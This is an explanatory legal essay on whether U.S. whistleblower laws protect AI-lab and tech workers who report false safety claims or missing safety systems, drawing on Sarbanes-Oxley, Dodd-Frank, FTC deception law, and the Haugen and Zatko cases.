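# Whistleblower protection for technology workers who report false safety claims or missing safety systems

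## What a whistleblower law has to cover

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report. Employers sometimes retaliate, for example by dismissing, demoting or threatening the worker, or by taking away their company shares. Whistleblower protection laws forbid retaliation only for reports that meet certain conditions. These reports are called protected disclosures, and the conditions differ a great deal from one law to the next.

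Existing whistleblower laws fit technology companies badly. Many of these companies, especially AI developers, make public safety promises that no law requires, and often only their employees can tell whether the companies keep them. An employee may learn that the company has seriously misled the public or a regulator, or that it lacks the people, tools or procedures to do what it promised. Whether the employee can report this without losing their job depends on which law applies, and in the United States quite possibly none does.

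### At-will employment and the federal patchwork

In every U.S. state except Montana, the law presumes that employment is "at will," which the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) explains as meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason except an illegal one. A whistleblower in those states therefore needs an exception to the at-will rule to be protected from dismissal. Montana's 1987 statute requires good cause for dismissal once a probationary period ends, and Montana State University lists retaliation for reporting an employer's violation of public policy among the discharges that the statute makes wrongful.

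Judges have created some protections against dismissal. The most common is the public-policy exception, which the legal publisher Thomson Reuters counts in 42 states. It lets a worker sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, such as a dismissal for reporting a crime. But according to NCSL, most states with the exception recognize only public policy found in their constitutions and statutes, which wouldn't include a company's own safety document. A worker might argue instead that the company's written assurances amount to an implied contract, but employers can prevent this with a clear disclaimer. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that even a whistleblower with a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will apply these judge-made protections.

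No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead passed many narrow ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) reviewed forty, eleven of them enacted after 1999. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces 25, and its *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) sorts them by sector: eight environmental, seven in transportation, five financial, three for consumer products, one for health insurance and one that applies across industries. Separate statutes cover truck drivers, seamen and people who report unsafe shipping containers.

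AI evaluators have no dedicated whistleblower statute. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, gives the tech industry as its example of a sector without one. Tech workers must instead try laws written for other purposes, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud. The gap was still open on 9 October 2026, when Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced a bill to protect whistleblowers at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency (*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

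### Six questions

Congress wrote whistleblower protections industry by industry, so the statutes differ widely. They can be compared on six questions: who may report, what they may report, whom they may report to, what they must believe for the report to be protected, what remedy they have if their employer retaliates, and whether a contract can waive these rights.

The first obstacle for a whistleblower is often whether the law covers them. Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, along with credit-rating organisations and the contractors of both. It may not cover employees of a private start-up. Some laws protect job applicants, interns and volunteers, while others protect only employees. LawAI argues that an AI law should cover contractors and independent auditors, because outsiders do some of the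 testing of AI models and may see a risk first. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, that such broad coverage may require developers to set up additional reporting channels for people who are not on their staff.

Most laws protect workers who report that their employer broke the law, or broke certain laws. Fewer laws protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. Illinois, for instance, protects an employee who reports an activity that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act gives civil servants similar protection. *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, recommends that legislators extend protection to reports of threats to the public interest.

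Statutes also differ in who may receive a protected report. Some protect only reports to named recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general, while others protect statements to the public. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's trade secrets by hiring one well-placed employee, and a public description of a dangerous capability might help someone reproduce it. LawAI suggests defining danger broadly but protecting only reports to a government office that can handle sensitive material.

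Most whistleblower laws can protect a worker whose report turns out to be wrong. The usual test is reasonable belief, which means that a person with the same knowledge could have believed the same thing. Illinois uses "good faith" instead. Protection for mistaken reports matters in a large company, where an employee sees only part of the work. Someone who reports that nobody ran a safety test may later discover that a team in another office did.

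All 25 statutes on OSHA's chart allow reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages, and nine add punitive damages, but some have short filing deadlines. Fourteen give a worker 180 days to file a complaint, while seven, including the general workplace safety law, give only 30. Under those seven, a worker who spends five weeks looking for a lawyer has usually lost the claim. According to the Ombuds, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but gives whistleblowers no way to seek relief. Most protections also cover only retaliation at work, so they don't help a former employee whose employer sues for defamation.

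A whistleblower law also has to keep workers from signing away its protections. Tech employers often require a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing confidential information, and American courts usually hold adults to what they sign. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce such a contract against a whistleblower, but an employee who can't predict the ruling may well keep quiet. Sarbanes-Oxley removes that uncertainty by barring any agreement or condition of employment from waiving the worker's rights. LawAI recommends that an AI statute copy that language.

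### Proving that the report cost the job

A worker who satisfies every condition still has to show why the employer acted, and employers seldom put their reasons in writing. The leading case on proving this concerns Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the securities firm UBS. SEC rules required Murray to certify that his reports to clients were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had given him a very strong review a couple of months earlier, told him to write what the business line wanted and then recommended removing him from the headcount. UBS fired Murray in February 2012. At trial, it attributed the firing to a difficult market and a $2 billion trading loss in London.

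The trial judge told the jury that Murray had to establish that he had engaged in protected activity, that UBS knew of it, that he suffered an adverse action, and that the activity was a "contributing factor" in that action. He did not have to prove that it was the main reason, or that UBS's stated reason was false. If he made his case on the balance of the evidence, UBS had to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired him anyway. Murray won, but an appeals court threw out the verdict, ruling that he also had to prove retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), holding that an employer that treats a worker worse because of a protected report breaks the law even if it bears the worker no ill will.

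The employer still has a real defence. UBS gave the Court a hypothetical in which an employee's whistleblowing drives away a client, the employee has no work left, and the company eliminates the position. The Court's method for deciding whether this is retaliation was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If the employer would have cut the position had the client left for some other reason, the employer wins.

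Congress first wrote the "contributing factor" test for federal civil servants in 1989, so they would not have to prove that their report was a "motivating" or "predominant" factor in the action taken against them. Sixteen of the 25 statutes on OSHA's chart now use this test. Six environmental statutes still require a motivating factor, and three statutes, including the general workplace safety law, require proof that the employer would not have acted without the report.

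Courts have not settled how much a report must contribute to a dismissal. The jury in Murray's case was told that a factor counts if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Second Circuit held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) that this wording was too loose, because the report must actually cause the dismissal or help to cause it, and vacated the $903,300 verdict again. The majority gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing then affects how the dismissal comes about without being a reason for it. One judge dissented. Ten other federal appeals courts have used the looser wording in their opinions, although the majority replied that none of them had considered it as a jury instruction. The Supreme Court declined to take the case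 up on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), which left Murray without a verdict nearly fourteen years after his dismissal.

### False statements and missing systems

The reports that matter most for safety promises are those about misrepresentation and missing systems. A company misrepresents safety when it makes a false or misleading statement, or tells a half-truth, about a product or how it manages risk. Its systems are missing when it lacks the staff, tools or procedures it would need to do what it promised.

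Misrepresentation resembles fraud and deceptive advertising, which legislators have long prohibited, but a missing safety system often resembles nothing in the statute book. If no law required a company to run a test, it is often lawful not to run it, or never to hire anyone who could. Bommasani and Singer's group give nearly the same example. They describe a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be a clear risk but violate no existing law, in which case an employee who reports it has no violation to report.

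The current and former AI company employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (summarised in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). LawAI gives a hypothetical example in which internal tests show that a model can, with a little manipulation, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If the release broke no law or regulation, a statute that protects only reports of violations would not protect a tester who warned the government.

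Protecting reports of "substantial and specific danger" probably works for a model like LawAI's, but it works less well for missing safety systems. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers the same phrase in the law for federal contractors, warns that experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a worker may struggle to prove such a danger. This is even harder when a lab has skipped its tests, because those tests would have shown whether the danger was specific. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover a report of untested models, but it would also require courts to judge beliefs about probabilities on which specialists cannot agree.

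### What AI companies have promised since 2023

The promises at issue are mostly voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), guarding their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reporting publicly on capabilities and safety, and empowering their trust and safety teams. Canada and the G7 also produced voluntary codes. At the Seoul summit in 2024 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on safety frameworks, published documents in which a company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. California's SB 53 has since made some of these frameworks binding.

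*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the four researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole group settled the rest.

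The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure must be right, because the three best companies met only two of the three indicators and the two others above zero could not have raised the average above 17%.

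These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publicising it could still score zero. Scores could also be too high. Several companies earned full marks for watermarking audio and images because they make no models that generate either, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them.

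The indicator most relevant to missing safety systems measured whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and publish some sign that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI, the top scorer overall, did not. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other fourteen companies had weak teams or merely said little about strong ones, but those companies' employees could.

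Outside reviewers could also check a company's safety claims, if the company let them in. But *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cautions that staff may withhold information from reviewers for fear of breaching their confidentiality agreements, and recommends robust whistleblower protections as one way to encourage them to speak. Some companies promise such protection. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says employees can report concerns about the framework "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". That promise is also voluntary, and an employee who doubts that the company keeps its other promises has some reason to doubt this one.

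### The test case

A hypothetical case makes the laws easier to compare. An evaluator at a privately held AI lab tests models for dangerous abilities. In its safety framework, the lab promises to run certain tests before every release. The evaluator finds that the lab has no team or tools to run these tests, then reads the lab's claim, in its public report on a new model, that it ran them. The evaluator tells a manager, then a regulator, then a journalist, and the lab dismisses the evaluator.

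The case involves both a misrepresentation and missing systems, and the order in which the evaluator spoke to the manager, the regulator and the journalist matters. Suppose that a law with a contributing-factor test protects what the evaluator told the manager and the regulator, but not what they told the journalist. The lab will presumably say that it dismissed the evaluator for leaking to the press. To succeed, it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the evaluator even if they had spoken only to the journalist. A lab that has always dismissed people for leaking could probably produce that evidence, but it would be much harder for a lab that had tolerated leaks until somebody called a regulator.

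How some laws apply depends on facts that this version leaves out, so four variations each change one fact. In the first, the lab is a listed company, with shareholders whom a false safety report could mislead. In the second, the evaluator is a contractor. In the third, the evaluator works for an outside organisation that tests the lab's models, and could lose access and future work but not a job at the lab. In the fourth, the lab has said nothing false about its tests, and the evaluator reports only that a model the lab is about to release could help someone kill a great many people.

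## Facebook, Frances Haugen and the securities laws

The evaluator's complaint about the lab's public report resembles Frances Haugen's 2021 complaints about Facebook. Haugen, a data scientist and product manager, left the company that May with thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. The nonprofit Whistleblower Aid also filed disclosures for her with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accusing Facebook of "material misrepresentations and omissions" in its statements to investors, as Hendrix reported in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (2021). She filed at least eight complaints, and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* published them that October, according to Silicon Republic's *8 SEC complaints filed by Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021).

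Haugen reported harm to teenagers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an investor-protection agency. No law required Facebook to remove hate speech or publish its research on young users, but in *Facebook (FB) whistleblower Frances Haugen has filed multiple complaints with the SEC*, Denzer quotes her lawyers as saying that a company with publicly traded shares is "required to not lie to its investors". The complaints therefore paired statements by Facebook officials with internal evidence that, according to the securities-law reporter Sherry (2021), contradicted them.

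One complaint concerned Facebook's claim that it removed more than 90% of the hate speech it identified before any user reported it. An internal document estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5% of all hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be true, because the public figure excluded hate speech that Facebook never found. Securities law can treat a half-truth like this as a false statement if the missing information would have mattered to investors.

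Another complaint, five pages long according to Just Security, dealt with harm to children. In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research had found social apps could benefit mental health. Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems. That makes the finding less alarming, but it still differs from what Zuckerberg described.

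Haugen also told the Senate that Facebook understaffed its counter-espionage and counter-terrorism teams. This report of missing systems gave the SEC little to enforce by itself, because it could support a securities case only if it showed that Facebook had told investors something false. In February 2022, Haugen's lawyers extended their approach with two more complaints, on climate and COVID-19 misinformation (The Hill, *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19 misinformation*). Legal experts called these filings "creative", according to SEJ's *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate*.

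The SEC is not publicly known to have taken enforcement action over the complaints. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, told investors that governments were investigating Haugen's allegations. The 33 states that sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users relied on consumer protection and children's privacy law. The SEC had used a similar theory against Facebook in 2019, when the company paid $100 million to settle charges that it had described misuse of user data as something that might happen when it knew that it already had. Haugen's case didn't test the ban on retaliation, because she had resigned before she went public.

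### When a false safety claim is securities fraud

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements and half-truths about material facts in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It applies only to people who misled investors knowingly or recklessly, although the SEC can use other provisions against negligent sellers of securities.

Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. *Basic* was about a company that denied it was negotiating a merger, but the reasoning also suits an untested AI model. Even a small chance that the model will cause a disaster could be material if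 the disaster would ruin the company.

A fall in the share price can be evidence that a fact was material, but it's often hard to interpret. Facebook's shares fell 4.9% on 4 October 2021, the day after Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes*. Facebook's services were also down for about six hours that day.

Courts are stricter about what a company claims to have done than about what it promises to do. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, who had championed the company's ethics code, resigned over breaches of it. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against the shareholders because such a code expresses aspirations rather than facts. An AI lab could defend the promises in its safety framework the same way, but it would have much more trouble defending a false report that it had run tests.

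*SEC v. SolarWinds* is probably the closest precedent for the evaluator's complaint. SolarWinds, a listed software company, posted a "Security Statement" on its website that described strong password rules and access controls. The SEC alleged that employees knew the description was false. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York allowed the fraud claim over this statement to proceed, even though SolarWinds wrote it for customers, because investors could read it too. But he dismissed the SEC's claim that the poor security was itself a failure of the "internal accounting controls" that listed companies must have. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraud.

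A company takes even less legal risk by saying nothing. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Under that ruling, a lab without a testing team risks liability if it implies that it has one, but not if it never mentions testing.

The SEC has brought cases over false claims about AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a formerly listed company that sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, when people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private start-up that had raised more than $40 million for a shopping app. The founder had allegedly told investors that AI completed the purchases, when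 contract workers were completing them by hand. Nate's shares were not publicly traded, but the anti-fraud rules still applied because it sold shares to private investors. Both cases concerned what a product could do, which obviously matters to investors. A whistleblower who reports a skipped safety test has to explain why investors would care about the test.

### Dodd-Frank protects people who go to the SEC

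Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. The law defines a whistleblower as an individual who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws, in a manner the SEC prescribes. It forbids any employer, publicly listed or not, to retaliate against a whistleblower.

Paul Somers lost his case because of that definition. He was a vice president of Digital Realty Trust, which fired him after he reported possible securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, as MTSU's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* recounts. Somers pointed out that Dodd-Frank also forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include reports to a supervisor. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in 2018, holding that someone who has not reported to the SEC is not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank.

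The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that Dodd-Frank's reference to Sarbanes-Oxley still protects an employee who reports both internally and to the SEC, and whose employer retaliates for the internal report. About 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first. An employee who does so has no Dodd-Frank protection until they also report to the SEC, and the SEC's rules now require them to do that in writing before the retaliation happens.

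Whistleblowers who meet these conditions can sue directly in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and their legal costs. The statute sets time limits of six years from the retaliation and three years from when the employee knew, or should have known, the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. SEC Rule 21F-17 also prohibits companies from obstructing reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements.

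Dodd-Frank also offers a reward. If original information leads to a successful SEC action with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblowers between 10 and 30% of the money it collects. The SEC chooses the percentage, taking into account how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. Whistleblowers can apply anonymously if they have a lawyer, but must identify themselves before they receive the money. Nobody could have earned an award from the Presto case, because the SEC did not fine the company.

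### Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports at listed companies

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees even if they report only to a manager, but it applies mainly to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. It also covers those companies' subsidiaries if their finances are included in the parent company's consolidated accounts. OSHA reproduces the text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

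The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct amounts to mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or that it violates an SEC rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. They may report it to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The list does not include journalists, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after telling a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's auditing.

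It is less clear how closely a whistleblower's report must relate to shareholders. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported colleagues for falsifying clinical data. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held that a report of mail or wire fraud need not involve fraud against shareholders. This ruling helps workers who believe a company is deceiving its customers about safety.

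In a later case, Christian Nielsen, a fire safety engineer at the listed engineering company AECOM, complained that a colleague was passing designs as approved without proper review. AECOM dismissed him. In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against him. It found that he could not reasonably have believed this was fraud against shareholders, because the link between the designs and shareholders' interests was too weak. The evaluator's complaint is similar. However, AECOM had many projects, whereas an AI lab may depend on one or two models, so a false claim about testing one of them should matter far more to its investors.

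Sarbanes-Oxley gives workers less time to file a retaliation claim than Dodd-Frank does, and it provides single rather than double back pay. Workers must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and they may take the case to a jury in federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. But Sarbanes-Oxley bars companies from forcing the dispute into private arbitration under an agreement the employee signed beforehand. Dodd-Frank's retaliation section has no such ban, and at least two federal appeals courts have allowed employers to send Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration.

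Sarbanes-Oxley also makes causation easier to prove. Under the contributing-factor test at issue in Trevor Murray's case against UBS, a worker does not have to prove retaliatory intent. The Court's syllabus in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC, 601 U.S. ___ (2024)* (2024) describes the framework as "meant to be plaintiff-friendly". Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation "because of" a report but does not contain that test, so a worker who relies on Dodd-Frank alone may have to prove more.

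The Court had already extended Sarbanes-Oxley to some employees of private companies in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds had to file reports with the SEC but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. The Court held, six to three, that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's contractors. Without that reading, almost nobody in a position to see fraud at a mutual fund would have had protection. The dissenting justices feared that the ruling would also cover people with no connection to a public company's accounts, such as a babysitter working for one of its employees.

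Lower courts have limited *Lawson*. In a 2014 Pennsylvania case, an employee of a private marketing firm reported that the firm was overcharging its client, the listed drug company Merck. The court refused to apply section 806 because Merck was the alleged victim of the fraud and had not deceived its shareholders.

### The evaluator under both laws

The lab in the test case is private. If it dismisses the evaluator after the conversation with the manager, neither law protects the evaluator, because Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't cover the lab and Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC. If the evaluator writes to the SEC before the lab acts, Dodd-Frank protects that report, as long as the evaluator reasonably believes the false claim about tests may have deceived investors. Writing only to the Federal Trade Commission or a state official would not be enough.

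The lab could still argue that it dismissed the evaluator for what they told the manager, not for the letter to the SEC. At a listed company that argument would fail, because Dodd-Frank protects a whistleblower's internal reports if Sarbanes-Oxley also protects them. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect such a report at a private lab, so the evaluator would probably have to prove that the lab dismissed them because of the letter.

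If the lab is publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley can protect the report to the manager from the start, as well as a report to any federal regulator. Given what happened to Nielsen, the evaluator would do well to mention investors. "We told the public that we ran these tests, and people are buying our shares because of it" is a much safer complaint than "we should have run these tests". Neither law protects the conversation with the journalist.

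A contractor at a listed lab would have a good argument for protection under *Lawson*. So would an employee of an outside testing organisation, if their employer punished them for reporting that the lab had misstated its results. But section 806 only forbids harm to a person's employment. If the lab stopped hiring the testing organisation, the employee might keep their job, and the organisation would have no claim because it is not an employee.

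*Lawson* might even cover some private labs. A lab that supplies models to a listed software company is in some sense that company's contractor, and its staff could argue that a false safety report ends up misleading the software company's shareholders. That would stretch the ruling, since the contractors in *Lawson*, Fidelity's advisers, did practically all of the funds' work.

The evaluator's case is hardest when the lab has said nothing false and the evaluator knows only that a model could help someone kill a great many people. At a private lab, that is not a securities violation. A publicly traded lab must disclose the material risks of investing in it, so the evaluator could report that it left this one out. The lab would reply that its filings already warn investors about misuse of its models, and a general warning might well be enough.

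### What changes when a lab lists its shares

These distinctions became much more important in 2026. SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in its public offering (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026), and its shares began trading on 12 June (Ruwitch, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, 2026). Anthropic filed its registration statement with the SEC on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). It then raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, but the commentator Parekh wrote in October that its offering was expected in 2027 (*AI*, 2026).

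Staff at Anthropic and at SpaceX's AI business can therefore now use section 806, while OpenAI's staff generally cannot. A company comes under section 806 only when its shares are registered or it acquires a duty to file reports. This normally happens when its registration statement takes effect, just before trading begins. Section 806 would probably not protect an employee dismissed after the company files the statement but before it takes effect.

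The difference is clearest for internal reports. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for employees to report possible violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Before the listing, employees who used it relied mainly on company policy for protection where federal securities claims left gaps. Now a report to a person with authority to investigate can be a protected disclosure if the employee reasonably believes that the violation also involves fraud or breaks an SEC rule. The law still does not protect reports of policy breaches that mislead nobody.

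When a company lists its shares, some of its safety language also becomes statements to investors. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's corporate form as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Broad language about commitment is hard to prove false, so an employee would do better to look for specific claims about tests and safeguards.

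Statements of opinion can mislead investors too. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect such an opinion to have some basis. By the same logic, a lab that tells investors it believes its model is safe could mislead them if it has never tested the model, even if its executives do believe the model is safe.

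An employee whose only complaint is that a prospectus is too optimistic has a weaker case. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger of AI "quite a lot". But the filing also contains 94 pages of risks, by Parekh's count, and how much weight to give each is largely a matter of judgement.

Listed companies must maintain "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring important information to the people who prepare their public filings. This duty comes close to a requirement to have safety systems. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had no adequate procedures for collecting and analysing complaints of workplace misconduct from across the company. The SEC did not have to show that Activision had misled anyone. The rule does not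 require a listed lab to run safety tests, but if the lab has no way to get worrying test results to its executives, an evaluator who reports this may be reporting a violation of an SEC rule, which section 806 covers.

### Whether Dodd-Frank already covers private labs

When a lab has lied to its investors about its safety tests, there is a good argument that AI workers need no new law. Dodd-Frank applies to any employer, and private labs sell securities too. They raise billions from investors and often pay staff partly in shares. The Nate case confirms that the SEC will pursue false claims about AI at a private company, and the evaluator needs only a reasonable belief that a violation may have occurred.

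The securities-law case is much weaker when an AI lab has lied only to the public. Large private investors can question executives and read confidential documents before they buy. If the lab tells them truthfully that it skipped the tests, then publishes a report claiming otherwise, it may have deceived the public but not its investors. Some investors may also prefer a lab that skips tests and releases its models sooner, at least until something goes wrong, and the lab could use this to argue that the false claim was not material.

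The evaluator would also have to recognise a safety problem as a securities problem and write to the SEC about it before losing their job. Many engineers would sensibly go to their manager first. Even if the evaluator reports to the SEC in time, the SEC can punish a lab for misleading its investors but has no general power to make it test a model or delay a release.

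## Twitter, Peiter Zatko and promises made to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles false safety claims that deceive customers rather than investors. It can also order a company that misled its users to build the missing protections it claimed to have. Twitter came under such an order in 2011. In 2022, its former head of security, Peiter Zatko, told the government that Twitter had never complied.

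The order followed two break-ins in 2009. Twitter had assured users that it protected their private information, but according to the FTC, almost every employee could take administrative control of the system. One intruder got in with a tool that guessed passwords automatically. Senator Markey's office says the FTC voted 5–0 for a settlement requiring Twitter to stop misleading users about security and set up a comprehensive security programme. An independent auditor had to assess the programme every other year for ten years, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

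In May 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for breaking the FTC's order. It had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertising. Loyola University Chicago's *Twitter Whistleblower Exposes FTC's Ineffective Efforts to Protect User Data* lists the stricter terms the FTC also imposed, including assessments by an FTC-approved third party and a duty to report security incidents to the agency within 30 days.

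### What Zatko said was missing

Zatko, a well-known hacker who uses the name Mudge, had run a cybersecurity grants programme at the Pentagon. Twitter hired him in late 2020, a few months after intruders took over the accounts of Joe Biden, Elon Musk and other prominent users. It fired him in January 2022. That July, Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that had represented Haugen, sent his disclosure of nearly 200 pages to the SEC, the Justice Department and the FTC.

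Many of Zatko's allegations were that Twitter lacked ordinary controls. He said engineers worked directly on the live product and handled real user data, which Security Magazine notes is not the practice at companies such as Google and Meta. He also said that about half of the company's staff had access to live systems, about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software, and roughly 30% of employees' computers blocked automatic security updates.

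He also accused Twitter of misleading the FTC. According to his disclosure, the agency asked whether Twitter deleted the data of people who closed their accounts, and the company answered that it "deactivated" the accounts. That answer could be literally true even if Twitter still had the data.

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his account inaccurate. It defended its record on the FTC order by pointing to the outside audits it had filed with the agency. KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?* reported that Twitter also said Zatko had taken no part in the audits and did not fully understand the company's obligations. According to the disclosure, however, his staff knew the FTC matter intimately and had told him that Twitter had never complied and was not on course to.

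The audits are weaker evidence than they seem. Zatko told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022 that the FTC largely let companies evaluate themselves, since assessors relied heavily on what the companies told them. But Zatko's evidence on compliance was partly second-hand too. A reasonable-belief test would probably protect such a report even if the staff had misread the order.

Senators pressed the FTC to act, and a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office urged it to investigate breaches of the order and any unfair or deceptive practices, and to seek civil penalties. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *ABC News* (2022), said Twitter faced no possibility of consequences "absent this whistleblower". The FTC investigated, and intensified its investigation after Musk bought the company in October 2022 and many of its security and privacy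 staff left. In November 2023 a federal judge refused the company's request to end the order. The FTC is not publicly known to have imposed a penalty over Zatko's allegations.

The FTC order did protect users in at least one case. In 2024 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress that Musk had instructed staff to give outside writers broad access to Twitter's internal systems, but security employees who knew about the FTC order had limited the access. An employee who can cite a binding order can refuse an instruction much more confidently than one who can cite only a company policy.

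### How a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, which makes a deception case easier to bring than a securities fraud case under Rule 10b-5.

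A company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never having tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general text.

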